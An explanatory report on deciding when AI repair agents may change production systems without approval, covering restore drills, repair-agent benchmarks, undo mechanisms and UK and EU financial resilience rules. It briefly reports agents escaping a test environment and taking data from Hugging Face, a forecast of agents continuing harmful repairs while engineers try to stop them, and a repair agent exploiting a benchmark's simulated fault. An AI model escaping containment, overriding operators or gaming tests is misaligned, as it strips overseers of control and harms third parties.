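An organisation that holds a drill every three months would need five years for 20 drills and about 75 years for 299. Alexey Grigorev, who now restores the DataTalks.Club database automatically every night, could reach 299 in ten months. If even one of the 20 drills had exceeded the limit, the plausible chance of exceeding it would rise to about 22%.

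These figures are upper bounds, and the real chance may be much lower, but they still matter when deciding whether to require approval. With the shop's earlier figures for its login service, approval becomes worthwhile once about 8% of errors exceed a limit. Twenty successful drills can't rule out a rate that high, so the shop would need 36 to show that it is right to do without a reviewer.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and that the chance is the same every time. Twenty restores of the same backup by the same engineer are closer to one drill repeated than to 20 separate ones. Over 75 years, or even five, the system would also change so much that the early results no longer applied.

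It also assumes that a real incident is no harder than a drill, but real incidents are usually harder. In a drill, staff know what has broken, the right people are available and nothing else needs restoring. Atlassian could not tell from its successful restores of single sites how long hundreds would take, and more drills of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The 1% in the table is therefore the chance of failing another drill, and the chance of exceeding the limit after an agent's error could be far higher.

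Drills are more informative if staff record how long each restore took, not just whether it met the limit. Twenty restores that took 5 to 7 hours against a 22-hour limit are much more reassuring than 20 that took 21 hours. If the next restore happens under the same conditions as the earlier ones, the chance that it will take longer than all *n* of them is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). This is 25% after three drills and about 5% after 20. A planner with only a few measurements should therefore expect some restores to take longer than any so far.

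### A safety factor and an expiry date

Condition (1) can allow for this if the planner multiplies the longest measured restore time by a safety factor:

time to notice + safety factor × longest measured time to restore + time to redo work ≤ tolerable downtime

Recovery time has to be measured for the worst damage the agent can cause. If the agent can delete many customers' records from a shared database, someone has to time how long it takes to restore them while the database stays in use. No reasonable safety factor could replace that test, since Atlassian's recovery may have taken up to 56 times its objective.

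The size of the factor is a matter of judgement, and it should be larger when there have been few drills. With a factor of 2, the shop's sales dashboard needs 8 + 2 × 4 + 2 = 18 hours, far below its limit of 72. The order database needs 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 hours and exceeds its limit of 4, although it met the original condition (1) with an hour to spare. A planner who doesn't want to choose a factor can calculate the largest one each system could bear:

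largest safety factor = (tolerable downtime − time to notice − time to redo work) ÷ longest measured time to restore

This ratio is 15.5 for the dashboard but about 1.7 for the order database, so a restore of the order database that took twice as long as expected would exceed its tolerable downtime.

Measurements also go out of date. If a system's data grows by 5% a month and restore time grows with it, a restore after a year takes 1.8 times as long as in the last test, which uses up nearly all of a safety factor of 2. After three months it takes only 1.16 times as long. The permission should therefore lapse when the last successful test is older than a set period, and the agent should need approval again until someone repeats the test. It should also lapse after a failed test or a major change to the system.

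The right interval between tests depends on how fast the system changes. The National AI Strategy Committee wants organisations with disaster recovery systems to hold a realistic drill at least once a year. Atlassian (2022) planned quarterly site-deletion exercises, starting at the scale of the April incident and getting larger. Quarterly tests would suit a growing database with a small margin, while a yearly test might be enough for the dashboard.

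An expiry date gives staff a reason to run the quickest test that will renew the permission. So the shop should write down in advance what each test must damage, how many systems staff must restore at once and who decides whether the data are correct. It should also pick the kind of damage at random from those the agent can cause, so that engineers don't prepare for only one.

A small organisation that can't afford large tests can often make the damage easier to repair instead. Atlassian (2022) reported in November that it had reduced the number of services able to delete data and was preparing to add a delay before whole sites are deleted. If an agent can only mark sites for deletion, staff need to test how quickly they can cancel the deletions. Cancelling is much simpler than extracting hundreds of customers' records from backups, but the test still has to cover hundreds of sites at once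 if the agent can mark that many.

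## AI agents that repair outages: the case for speed and the limits of undo

When a permission lapses, the agent has to ask a person before each change. This usually takes a few minutes of someone's time, but if the change would repair a system that is down, the wait prolongs the outage.

The problem is worst for the most important systems. A service with a 99.99% availability target may be down for 52.6 minutes a year. If the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the alerts, one night-time outage uses 29% of the year's allowance before anyone tries a repair. In October 2025, AWS's engineers took 50 minutes just to trace the DynamoDB failure to its DNS records. A bad repair would also do the most harm on such a service. The permission rule accounts for that harm but not for the delay, so it requires approval for the systems that can tolerate the least downtime.

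### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose the fictional online shop's checkout is down. An agent has found a likely repair, and the shop has paged an engineer. If the agent waits for approval, the outage lasts longer whenever the repair would have worked. If it acts immediately, it may carry out a harmful repair that the engineer would have stopped. Acting immediately is better on average when

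chance of success × wait × loss per minute > chance of harm × share of harmful repairs the engineer would stop × (extra outage × loss per minute + permanent loss)

Permanent loss is the damage that remains after the system is restored, such as lost orders that nobody can recover. The earlier formula for the cost of approval included only the reviewer's time.

Suppose a checkout outage costs the shop $1,000 a minute and the engineer takes 15 minutes to approve a repair. The repair has a 60% chance of working and a 10% chance of prolonging the outage by an hour. The engineer would catch half of the harmful repairs. Waiting adds 0.6 × 15 = 9 minutes to the average outage, while acting immediately adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes. The agent should therefore act without waiting for approval, which saves the shop $6,000 on average.

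The answer would be the same for a service that loses $10 a minute. If no loss is permanent, the loss per minute cancels out, because the delay and the mistake both cost more on a more important system. A high recovery tier is therefore not enough reason to make a repair agent wait.

If a harmful repair would also permanently destroy $200,000 worth of orders, acting immediately costs $13,000 on average and waiting costs $9,000, so the agent should ask first. The two options cost the same when the permanent loss is $120,000, or only $1,200 for the $10-a-minute service.

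These averages treat every minute of an outage as equally bad, which stops being true near the tolerable downtime. The shop can deal with this by limiting how long the agent may keep trying:

time for the agent = tolerable downtime − time already lost − time a person would need to finish the repair

A shop can tolerate 30 minutes of checkout downtime. If it noticed the fault after 2 minutes and an engineer taking over would need 15, the agent has 13 minutes to try repairs and undo any that don't work.

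### Agents as first responders

Boris Tane argued in a 2026 blog post, *On-Call is Now Theatre*, that AI agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers. He wants agents to respond to alerts first, fix what they can, and page a person only when they can't work something out, handing over the evidence they have collected. Tane has started a company based on this idea, though he expects most teams not to adopt it.

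In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some teams to try it and many of the repairs to succeed. His objection is about outages the agents can't handle. Tane assumes the agents would then call a person, but Hochstein thinks they might keep trying and make things worse. People would then arrive late to a problem that was already too hard for the agents and now includes the effects of several failed repairs. He can imagine engineers having to fight agents that are still making changes.

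He bases this on how control systems behave. A controller has to be complex to cope with many different situations, but the more complex it is, the harder it is for people to predict. He also cites an OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals in ways their developers hadn't expected. He thinks a better model might be even harder to predict, because its behaviour could become more complex without becoming more human.

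Hochstein is forecasting and gives no example of a repair agent causing such an outage. But simpler automation has done something similar, such as Redshift's automatic replacement of machines during the AWS outage.

A rare disaster can also cancel the time saved by many quick repairs. Suppose that, in addition to the risks already counted, one repair in 100 prolongs the checkout outage by 20 hours. If the engineer stops half of these, the rest add 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 6 minutes to the average outage, which cancels the advantage of acting immediately. The shop would need about 300 repairs without such a disaster to rule out a rate that high.

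Paging the engineer when the agent starts work, instead of when it gives up, would limit the damage. It would also wake people for outages that the agent fixes, which Tane wants to avoid. A team that trusts its agent with minor faults could give it five minutes before paging anyone. Either way, the engineer needs a list of everything the agent has changed and a switch that stops it.

### How well agents repair faults

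Researchers test repair agents by setting up a realistic online service, breaking it on purpose and letting an agent investigate. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created 90 such problems because they considered two earlier collections, AIOpsLab and ITBench, too simple. The agent submits a written diagnosis, which a language model marks against a checklist. The agent then attempts a repair, and software checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

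The agents tested were Claude Code and Codex, which are general coding agents, and STRATUS, a specialised repair agent that can undo its own changes. Each agent attempted every problem three times.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Average time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 12.9 min |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 22.5 min |
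| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 11.7 min |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 6.3 min |

Runs that reached the 30-minute limit count as 30 minutes. Three of the four averages are shorter than the 15 minutes an engineer might need just to start work. In a second set of runs, the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances like those in real systems. Every agent then misdiagnosed problems more often, because they tended to pursue the first thing that looked abnormal.

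The agents did much worse on 13 problems with kinds of failure that the older collections lacked. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.8% of runs on problems from the older collections, but in 28.2% of runs on the new ones. The rate fell from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex and from 63.7% to 17.9% for STRATUS with Sonnet. The new problems include faulty disks and metastable failures, the self-sustaining overloads that prolonged the AWS outage. In one metastable problem, a brief shortage of processing power combines with a retry setting (up to 30 retries, with a short wait before each) to flood the service with requests. No agent identified both interacting causes in any metastable problem. Metastable failures also last longest when people handle them, so the agents were weakest where faster repair would help most.

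Agents often fixed faults they hadn't understood. On the new kinds of failure, Claude Code repaired the fault in 74.4% of runs but diagnosed it correctly in only 38.5%. Clark and colleagues observed agents recognising a symptom and applying a familiar remedy, or trying one explanation after another until the service recovered. This can restore the service, but if no remedy works, the engineer who takes over is left with several changes and a wrong diagnosis.

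SREGym's results don't show the chance of harm needed for the comparison, because a failed repair may have made the outage worse or had no effect. The GuardedAct trials described earlier suggest that the risk from unchecked repairs could be substantial. The newest model in SREGym dates from March 2026, and current models would probably do better.

Amazon sells AWS DevOps Agent for this work, and Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent. Before switching one on, a customer should check what its default settings let it change without approval and what its role allows. An organisation that followed Microsoft's guidance on production changes would let such an agent diagnose faults and propose repairs, but would require approval before the agent carried them out.

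### How undo works

The usual compromise is to let an agent act unsupervised only where someone can undo the action. In the comparison above, a harmful repair adds less downtime if the undo is fast and causes no permanent loss if the undo is complete, so there is little reason to wait.

The simplest kind of undo restores a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state. This works well for settings, which seldom change, but less well for a busy database, which loses any entries made since the snapshot. Someone also has to take the snapshot before the change. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as irreversible if the agent can't restore the earlier state with the information it has when it tries to recover. By that definition, changing a timeout from 5 seconds to 50 is irreversible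 if nobody recorded the original value.

A transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. When a bank moves money between two accounts, its database keeps the withdrawal provisional until the deposit has also succeeded, then commits both. If either fails, it aborts and discards both. This prevents a half-finished change, but a database can't discard a payment that another company has already processed.

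To undo a payment, the organisation needs a compensating action such as a refund. The 1987 database paper "Sagas" describes how to build long processes from steps that each have a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, the second and the first. This doesn't quite restore the original state, because a customer who gets a refund may already have paid an overdraft fee.

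*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns these differences into a score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse can score 1. One that needs compensation scores lower, depending on what the compensation fails to restore, and one that uses something up or has an outside effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step, and the software blocks anything below 0.8.

Blocking sometimes prevented agents from doing their jobs. In simulated customer service for an airline, it raised the average task score of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 but lowered the scores of the two strongest. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure task completion, not harm prevented, so the blocking may still have been worthwhile. A repair agent under the same restriction could face an outage it has no permitted way to end, and would then have to call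 a person.

### STRATUS: undo a repair that makes matters worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply transactions to outages. STRATUS consists of several agents. Those that detect and diagnose faults can only read from the system. A mitigation agent makes the changes, an undo agent reverses them, and only one of these two can act at a time. STRATUS judges the state of the system with a single number:

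severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete failure has infinite severity. A repair proceeds as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its severity.
2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. It keeps the changes if the severity is the same or lower, and otherwise undoes them all.
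4. If the fault is still there, the mitigation agent tries a different plan from the restored state.

To make step 3 possible, STRATUS saves the state of each component before changing it and reverses the changes from latest to earliest. It rejects commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it, which has much the same effect as Railway's delayed deletion.

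In one example, a repair replaces a program with a faulty version and raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which returns the severity to 15. In another, the severity rises from 12 to 18 while machines are out of service and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. Chen and colleagues prove that no completed repair attempt can leave the severity higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent is changing the system.

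Customers still experience the 30 while it lasts. The formula also has no term for lost data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may fail to recognise some destructive commands. If the rules missed one, a repair that cleared the alerts by discarding unprocessed orders would count as an improvement. The shop could prevent this by including its automatic comparison of orders with payments in the severity score.

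Using GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, while the best alternative agent repaired 6. On the same 13 faults:

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 1.2 min |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 | 20.4 min |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 | 13.5 min |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt. Six extra repairs is a large gain, although the exact difference is uncertain with only 13 faults. The average time of 13.5 minutes would slightly exceed the 13 minutes the shop can give its agent. The best alternative took 3.7 minutes.

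STRATUS also repaired 9 of ITBench's 18 faults (50%), while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2%. This result is less convincing because in eight problems, STRATUS exploited a simulated fault that disappeared when a component was restarted. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

In SREGym, STRATUS with Sonnet had the highest repair rate, and Clark and colleagues attribute this to its ability to undo actions and retry. STRATUS made 3.8 attempts on average when its diagnosis was wrong. But its repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances, while Claude Code, using the same model without STRATUS's undo software, stayed at about 76%. Several researchers worked on both STRATUS and SREGym, so this isn't an independent test. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of reliability research, notes that the evidence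 for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### Effects that remain after an undo

*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) reports an experiment on changes to AI agents themselves and distinguishes restoring a system from repairing what it did in the meantime. Wang and Qi work at Uniphore, whose platform automatically improves its customers' agents by changing their instructions, tool definitions, skills or model weights. The platform keeps the old version of each, so it can reverse any of these changes with a single write. Reversing a change never takes back answers the agent has already given or tool calls it has already made.

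Wang and Qi tested this by editing the instructions of an airline customer-service agent. Without any edits, 95% of test tasks had the same outcome in two runs. When they edited the instructions and then restored the saved copy, the figure was again 95%. They then had a model write three undos without seeing the old instructions. With these, the share of matching outcomes averaged 16 percentage points below the normal level. The size of the gap is uncertain because the three undos were similar and were tested on different tasks from those used for the saved copy, but keeping the old version clearly worked better than reconstructing it.

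The lasting effects came from the period when the edits were live. Three edits changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of 50 tasks, compared with 8% with no edit. The average was about 17 percentage points above this normal variation. Across the three edits, 18 outcomes improved and 20 got worse, so the average success rate barely moved. A change could therefore pass a health check based only on averages and still give many customers a different result.

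The experiment covered only edits to an agent's instructions, not changes to infrastructure, where restoration is usually harder because the data keep changing. Both kinds of change can have effects that remain after the change is reversed. If an agent sets a wrong price in a shop that takes 600 orders an hour, and STRATUS reverses the change after 10 minutes, 100 orders still have the wrong price. A faster undo would reduce that number, but the shop would still have to correct each remaining order separately.

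Automatic undo also depends on a check that detects the damage. Wang and Qi found that one of their company's checks, which was supposed to penalise unbalanced training data, gave the same score at every level of imbalance in 9 of 37 configurations. It never reported an error. They recommend removing whatever a check is supposed to measure and seeing whether the score changes. The shop could do this by breaking a copy of checkout and checking that the severity rises.

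Outages also cause lasting effects because confirmations get lost. If an agent sends a refund and gets no reply, the refund may or may not have gone through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites two benchmarks that measured duplicated actions in such cases. In UndoBench, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated writes that were still in progress or arrived a second time in 56% to 74% of episodes.

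An idempotency key, a label that lets the receiving service recognize and ignore a second copy of a request, cut the duplicate rate in LIMBO from 28% to 4%. However, a language model may word its second request differently, and a key calculated from the wording would then not match. The software around the agent should therefore assign the key once and reuse it for every attempt.

Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint can make duplicate refunds more likely, because the agent may no longer have a record of the first one. Wang and colleagues review several systems that address this. Cordon holds outgoing effects in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. ACRFence logs irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them, and Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change. All of them still depend on how the outside service behaves, and a compensating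 action can fail, for instance if the customer has closed the account that should receive a refund.

Going back to a checkpoint may not stop the agent from repeating its mistake. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. An AI model made these judgements, with little human checking. None of the runs changed an outside system, so the analysis can't show how often an agent's actions have effects that restoring a checkpoint wouldn't undo. But it does support STRATUS's approach of trying a different plan after each undo.

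El Hamraoui and colleagues take a stricter approach to agents that have strayed from their task. Their recovery software sends the case to a person if the agent has written anything, because rolling back its message history doesn't reverse what it did elsewhere. They plan for later versions to reverse some writes automatically. A repair agent couldn't work under the current rule, since every repair is a write. The shop could let its agent restart servers and change settings whose old values it has saved, and require approval for anything that sends money or messages.

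### Hurried patches in November 2026

Security patches raise the same conflict, except that waiting leaves a flaw open to attackers. In November 2026, outages affected an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA), as well as Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. Officials said a coordinated cyberattack was not the cause. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly implemented patches. The Washington Sun reported that the banks' chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing.

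The patches fixed flaws that AI models had found faster than staff could deal with them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed some of the outages to a "deluge of patches".

Forlini describes people under pressure to install patches, so these outages don't show how an unsupervised agent would perform, but they suggest that hurrying causes mistakes even when people are involved. Amit Shah, who founded an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Approving a patch without seeing those systems adds a delay and catches few mistakes.

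Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit group, defends rushing updates. He says staff don't always have time to test every one, because attackers can exploit known flaws. He expects fewer patches once organisations have fixed the underlying problems, and he compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

Whether he is right about a particular patch depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose testing takes two days, and an attack through the flaw would cost a bank $10 million. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, waiting costs 2 × 0.001 × $10 million = $20,000 on average. If 2% of untested patches cause a $3 million outage and testing would catch half of those, skipping the test costs 0.02 × 0.5 × $3 million = $30,000 on average, so the bank should test first. But if attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance is 1%, waiting costs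 $200,000, and the bank should install the patch immediately.

The risk also grows with the number of patches. If each untested patch has the same 2% chance of causing an outage, a bank that installs 500 of them should expect ten outages, and several at once would be harder to trace and reverse than one. The bank would do better to skip testing only for the few patches that fix flaws attackers are already using, and test the rest in order of risk.

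## Financial regulators' limits on disruption, and errors that cause no outage

A bank deciding whether to test a patch has to consider more than its own losses, because regulators limit how much it may disrupt the services that customers and markets rely on. These limits resemble tolerable downtime but cover more kinds of harm, so they could be a stricter basis for deciding what an AI agent may do unsupervised. The limits are less useful for errors that do harm while every system keeps running.

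### How the UK rules work

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how a wider range of firms treat customers and behave in markets. Their rules on operational resilience took effect on 31 March 2022, and the PRA gave firms until 31 March 2025 to be able to stay within their limits on disruption.

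A firm first identifies its important business services. Under the PRA's rules, a service is important if it is provided to people or organisations outside the firm and its disruption could threaten the firm's soundness, the stability of the UK financial system or, for insurers, the protection of policyholders. Payroll doesn't qualify by itself, because its users are inside the firm.

For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it can tolerate. The tolerance must include a time limit, such as 24 hours or the end of the day, and must hold at peak times. It can also include a volume or value, for example that the service must not fall below a certain share of its normal capacity for a certain period. The firm assumes a disruption will happen and ignores how likely or frequent it is, so an impact tolerance, like tolerable downtime, limits only a single disruption.

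The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, including those at its suppliers. In the PRA's example, a firm can't execute a trade until its risk management department clears it, so the clearance process has to be resilient too. The firm uses the tolerance to set each resource's requirements, which can include a recovery time objective (RTO) and a recovery point objective (RPO).

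Finally, the firm tests whether it could stay within its tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* tells firms to consider the corruption, deletion or manipulation of critical data, and a faulty agent could cause any of these. The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed a tolerance. The board approves the services and tolerances. The FCA expects a firm to report any tolerance it fails to meet.

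### Services, and other people's losses

An ordinary business impact analysis can also start with products and services, but it usually sets limits for individual systems, based on what the organisation itself would lose. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience*, a paper by the UK regulators, describes how the proposals behind the rules asked firms to consider effects beyond their own commercial interests.

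The difference can change what an agent may do. The PRA gives the example of a custodian, a firm that holds securities for investment managers. After six hours of disruption, its clients can't settle their trades and consumers may suffer. After eight hours, the damage to its reputation threatens the custodian itself. Suppose an agent maintains the custodian's records, and it would take seven hours to notice an error, restore the records and redo the lost work. The agent needs approval because, although recovery would finish an hour before the custodian itself is threatened, it would exceed the six-hour limit for clients.

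The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to do a business impact analysis. They must set an RTO and an RPO for each function, taking into account whether it is critical or important and how an outage could affect market efficiency. They must also test their recovery plans at least once a year. The act regulates recovery objectives directly, whereas UK firms start with a tolerance for the whole service.

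EU law also sets some limits directly. A central counterparty, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, must be able to recover its critical functions within two hours, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Components of the ICT business continuity policy*.

Two of the EU act's recovery requirements would improve the permission rule's inputs. A firm that restores backups on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the source system and protected from unauthorised access, which helps keep them out of an agent's reach. After an incident, the firm must also check and reconcile its data, and the time this takes should be counted in condition (1).

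### Whether any rule limits an agent's autonomy

No financial regulator appears to have tied an agent's autonomy to these tolerances. In May 2026 the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models), but it deals with cyberattacks. They warn that these models can already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They tell firms to fix vulnerabilities faster, using automation where appropriate, while controlling the operational risks of doing so. The statement doesn't specify which fixes an agent may make without approval, and a closing note says it isn't intended to introduce new expectations.

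Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap* that existing UK rules cover AI, because a firm must map and test whatever an important service relies on. The FCA has said it doesn't plan AI-specific rules. A UK bank may therefore choose how much autonomy to give an agent, but it must stay within its tolerance in a severe but plausible disruption, whether or not a person approved the change that caused it.

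The EU act comes closer to restricting unsupervised actions, though not through recovery limits. Firms must ensure that all changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". The act doesn't explicitly require a person to approve each change. A bank might argue that its managers had approved a whole class of changes in advance, but a supervisor might not accept that argument.

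Other countries have taken different approaches. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk. In July, Singapore's monetary authority and its industry partners published a reference design that checks an agent's identity, authority and risk thresholds before each action takes effect. A bank could use its recovery limits to set some of those thresholds.

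### The objection that tolerances are guesses

David Lindstedt and Mark Armour reject business impact analysis. Their approach, Adaptive Business Continuity, replaces it with a cycle of measuring and improving an organisation's ability to recover. ASIS International's *Book Review* (2018) reports their argument that these analyses quickly go out of date and aren't useful for planning. In DRJ's *(Re)introducing Adaptive Business Continuity*, Armour calls it "wasted effort" to decide in advance which services to restore first, because priorities change in a disaster. His example is the Covid lockdowns, which drastically changed what customers wanted.

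Others accept part of the criticism. ASIS International's *For Business Continuity, Accept the Unexpected* describes many RTOs and RPOs as subjective or arbitrary, and says they work best where a regulation or safety concern fixes the time. David Window, who teaches the traditional method, recalls in BCI's *Throwing the BIA Baby Out with Bathwater?* (2025) that his first analysis was largely a wish list with "some arbitrary guesses". He still defends the method if it starts with what senior managers can tolerate. He writes that they rarely carry out the analysis themselves but will take the time to contradict a finished one if someone gives it to them.

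The UK rules discourage such guesses by requiring the board to approve each tolerance and the firm to justify it in writing and keep the record for at least six years. But testing shows only whether the firm can recover within its tolerance, not whether the tolerance is right. A bank that sets a limit of three days when its customers can manage for only one could pass every test. Supervisors can challenge the figure, and a real outage may show it was wrong.

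Armour's argument about disasters is weaker for an agent's permissions, because an agent does most of its work in normal conditions. His cycle would also supply measured recovery times, but the permission rule needs a limit to compare them with. BCI's *Analyzing the I in BIA* calls omitting the limit the "first fatal mistake".

A planner can check how wrong an estimated limit would have to be to change the decision. The fictional online shop's sales dashboard needs 14 hours to recover and has an estimated tolerable downtime of 72 hours. The true limit could be less than a quarter of that estimate without changing the decision. The dashboard's RPO has less room for error. The shop could lose 20 hours of data and has said it can accept losing 24, so if the true limit is 18, the agent should not work unsupervised. Managers should spend their time on the estimates where a small error would change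 the decision.

### Errors that leave the service running

A more serious problem is that some errors never stop a service. Shelby describes a credit model that decides whether to lend to an applicant. The lender starts to attract customers unlike those the model was built for. The model still scores every application on time and every measure of availability looks healthy, but its decisions get steadily worse. Shelby calls the service "continuously available and continuously wrong". An agent that retrained the model badly or changed its data could cause the same kind of failure.

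Suppose a lender would lose £40,000 a day if its loan service closed, and can tolerate losing £120,000, so its tolerable downtime is three days. Now suppose the service stays open, but a faulty model approves 20 loans a day that the lender should have refused, and each eventually costs it £3,000. The lender loses £60,000 a day and reaches its £120,000 limit in two days. If it notices only when borrowers miss payments, 90 days later, it has made 1,800 bad loans and lost £5.4 million.

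Suspending the service would have done less harm than continuing it. The PRA recognises that this can be the case, for example when a firm can't be sure of the integrity of its data.

The permission rule would catch this error if the planner entered 90 days as the time to notice, because the lender would fail condition (1). But a planner who thinks only of outages might enter five minutes. Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026) suggests asking how staff would know if an AI system's outputs had been wrong for 24 hours. It also warns that staff who switch to manual work may inherit the system's errors, and that a firm can meet its RTO and still have a service it can't trust.

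Shelby rightly argues that a tolerance based only on time would record no breach in the credit example, but the regulators' texts already cover more than time. Under the PRA's statement, a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance. The EU act's definition of a critical or important function, which appears in Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*, covers defective performance as well as stoppages. The firm still has to decide how many wrong decisions are too many and how to count them.

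Shelby proposes that firms set this threshold in advance, watch for changes in the data a model receives, and test its outputs on cases with known answers. A fixed set of old cases would miss the fault in the credit example, because the model still judges the original kind of customer well. The lender would need test cases from the new group. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is harder when an outside provider runs the model and can change it without notice.

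### Harm that no restore reverses

Faster detection doesn't help much when the harm is immediate. The total harm from an error has two parts:

total harm = harm done at once + harm that grows until recovery

Tolerable downtime limits only the part of the harm that grows over time. Suppose a bank can do without an archive of customers' passports for two weeks, and without a list of meeting rooms for just as long. A time-based limit would treat the two equally, though an agent that published the passports would do far more harm than one that published the room list. Shortening the archive's limit to an hour wouldn't help, because publishing the passports takes only seconds. An agent that only reads the archive doesn't change anything, so the two conditions wouldn't restrict it at all.

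Risk and Resilience Hub reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test escaped their isolated environment and took information from Hugging Face, another AI company. Restoring from a backup cannot make disclosed information secret again.

| Error | What remains after a restore | Limit to add |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Loans already made to the wrong people | Number of wrong decisions before someone notices |
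| Mistaken payments | Money the recipients may not return | Value of each payment and of all payments in an hour |
| Disclosed data | Copies in other people's hands | Which records the agent can read and where it can send them |
| Injury | The injury | Safety devices the agent can't override |

The PRA's optional limits on volume and value apply to transactions that a disruption interrupts, so they don't cover payments that go through by mistake.

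For wrong decisions, a firm can use:

wrong decisions per day × days to notice ≤ most wrong decisions the firm can accept

The lender can accept a loss of £120,000, or 40 bad loans. At 20 bad loans a day, it has to notice the problem within two days. If the model decided only a quarter of the applications alone and staff checked the rest, there might be five bad loans a day, and the lender would have eight days to notice.

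Payments need a similar limit:

most the agent may pay per hour = largest acceptable loss ÷ hours to notice a mistaken payment

Suppose the online shop lets an agent issue refunds and checks them once a day. If the shop can accept losing $6,000 between checks, the agent may pay out at most $250 an hour. With hourly checks, the limit rises to $6,000 an hour. The limit has to apply to all the shop's agents together, since ten agents with separate limits of $250 could lose $2,500 an hour. The shop could also hold each refund for a day before sending it, which would give staff time to cancel mistakes.

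Averages and hourly caps are unsuitable for limiting injuries. If an agent restarts a warehouse robot while a technician is inside its cage, the technician may be hurt even if the robot works perfectly a second later. The organisation should use a physical switch that cuts the robot's power whenever the cage is open. For other irreversible acts, it can withhold the tool from the agent or require approval for each use.

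### Shelby's matrix

Shelby also proposes ranking a firm's AI systems with a matrix that combines how critical an AI component is to an important service with how easily the firm could manage without it. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or provider, degradable if it could fall back in time on a manual process or simpler software, and irreducible if it could do neither.

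| Tier | Criticality | Can the firm manage without it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | Yes | Rehearse the alternative regularly |
| 3 | Low | No | Monitor it in case it becomes critical |
| 4 | Low | Yes | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

A customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 if the bank still has enough trained staff to answer the calls. A model that looks for suspicious payments is in Tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the rules-based software it replaced. Shelby points out that a documented fallback without staff or resources isn't a control. This also applies to an agent's permissions, because a bank can't safely suspend an agent if nobody remembers how to do its work.

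The matrix ranks how much a firm depends on an AI component, not how much harm the component could do. It therefore can't show what an agent may change, and neither can the agent's own recovery tier. Shelby acknowledges that the matrix's two scales are qualitative and suggests replacing them with measured ones.

### Autonomy tiers and reflexive approval

Hsu and colleagues address what an agent may do. They propose that a bank publish a profile for each agent, in which the bank claims that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated setting, for listed kinds of action and under listed controls. The proposal is a working draft connected with MLCommons, a non-profit group, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator.

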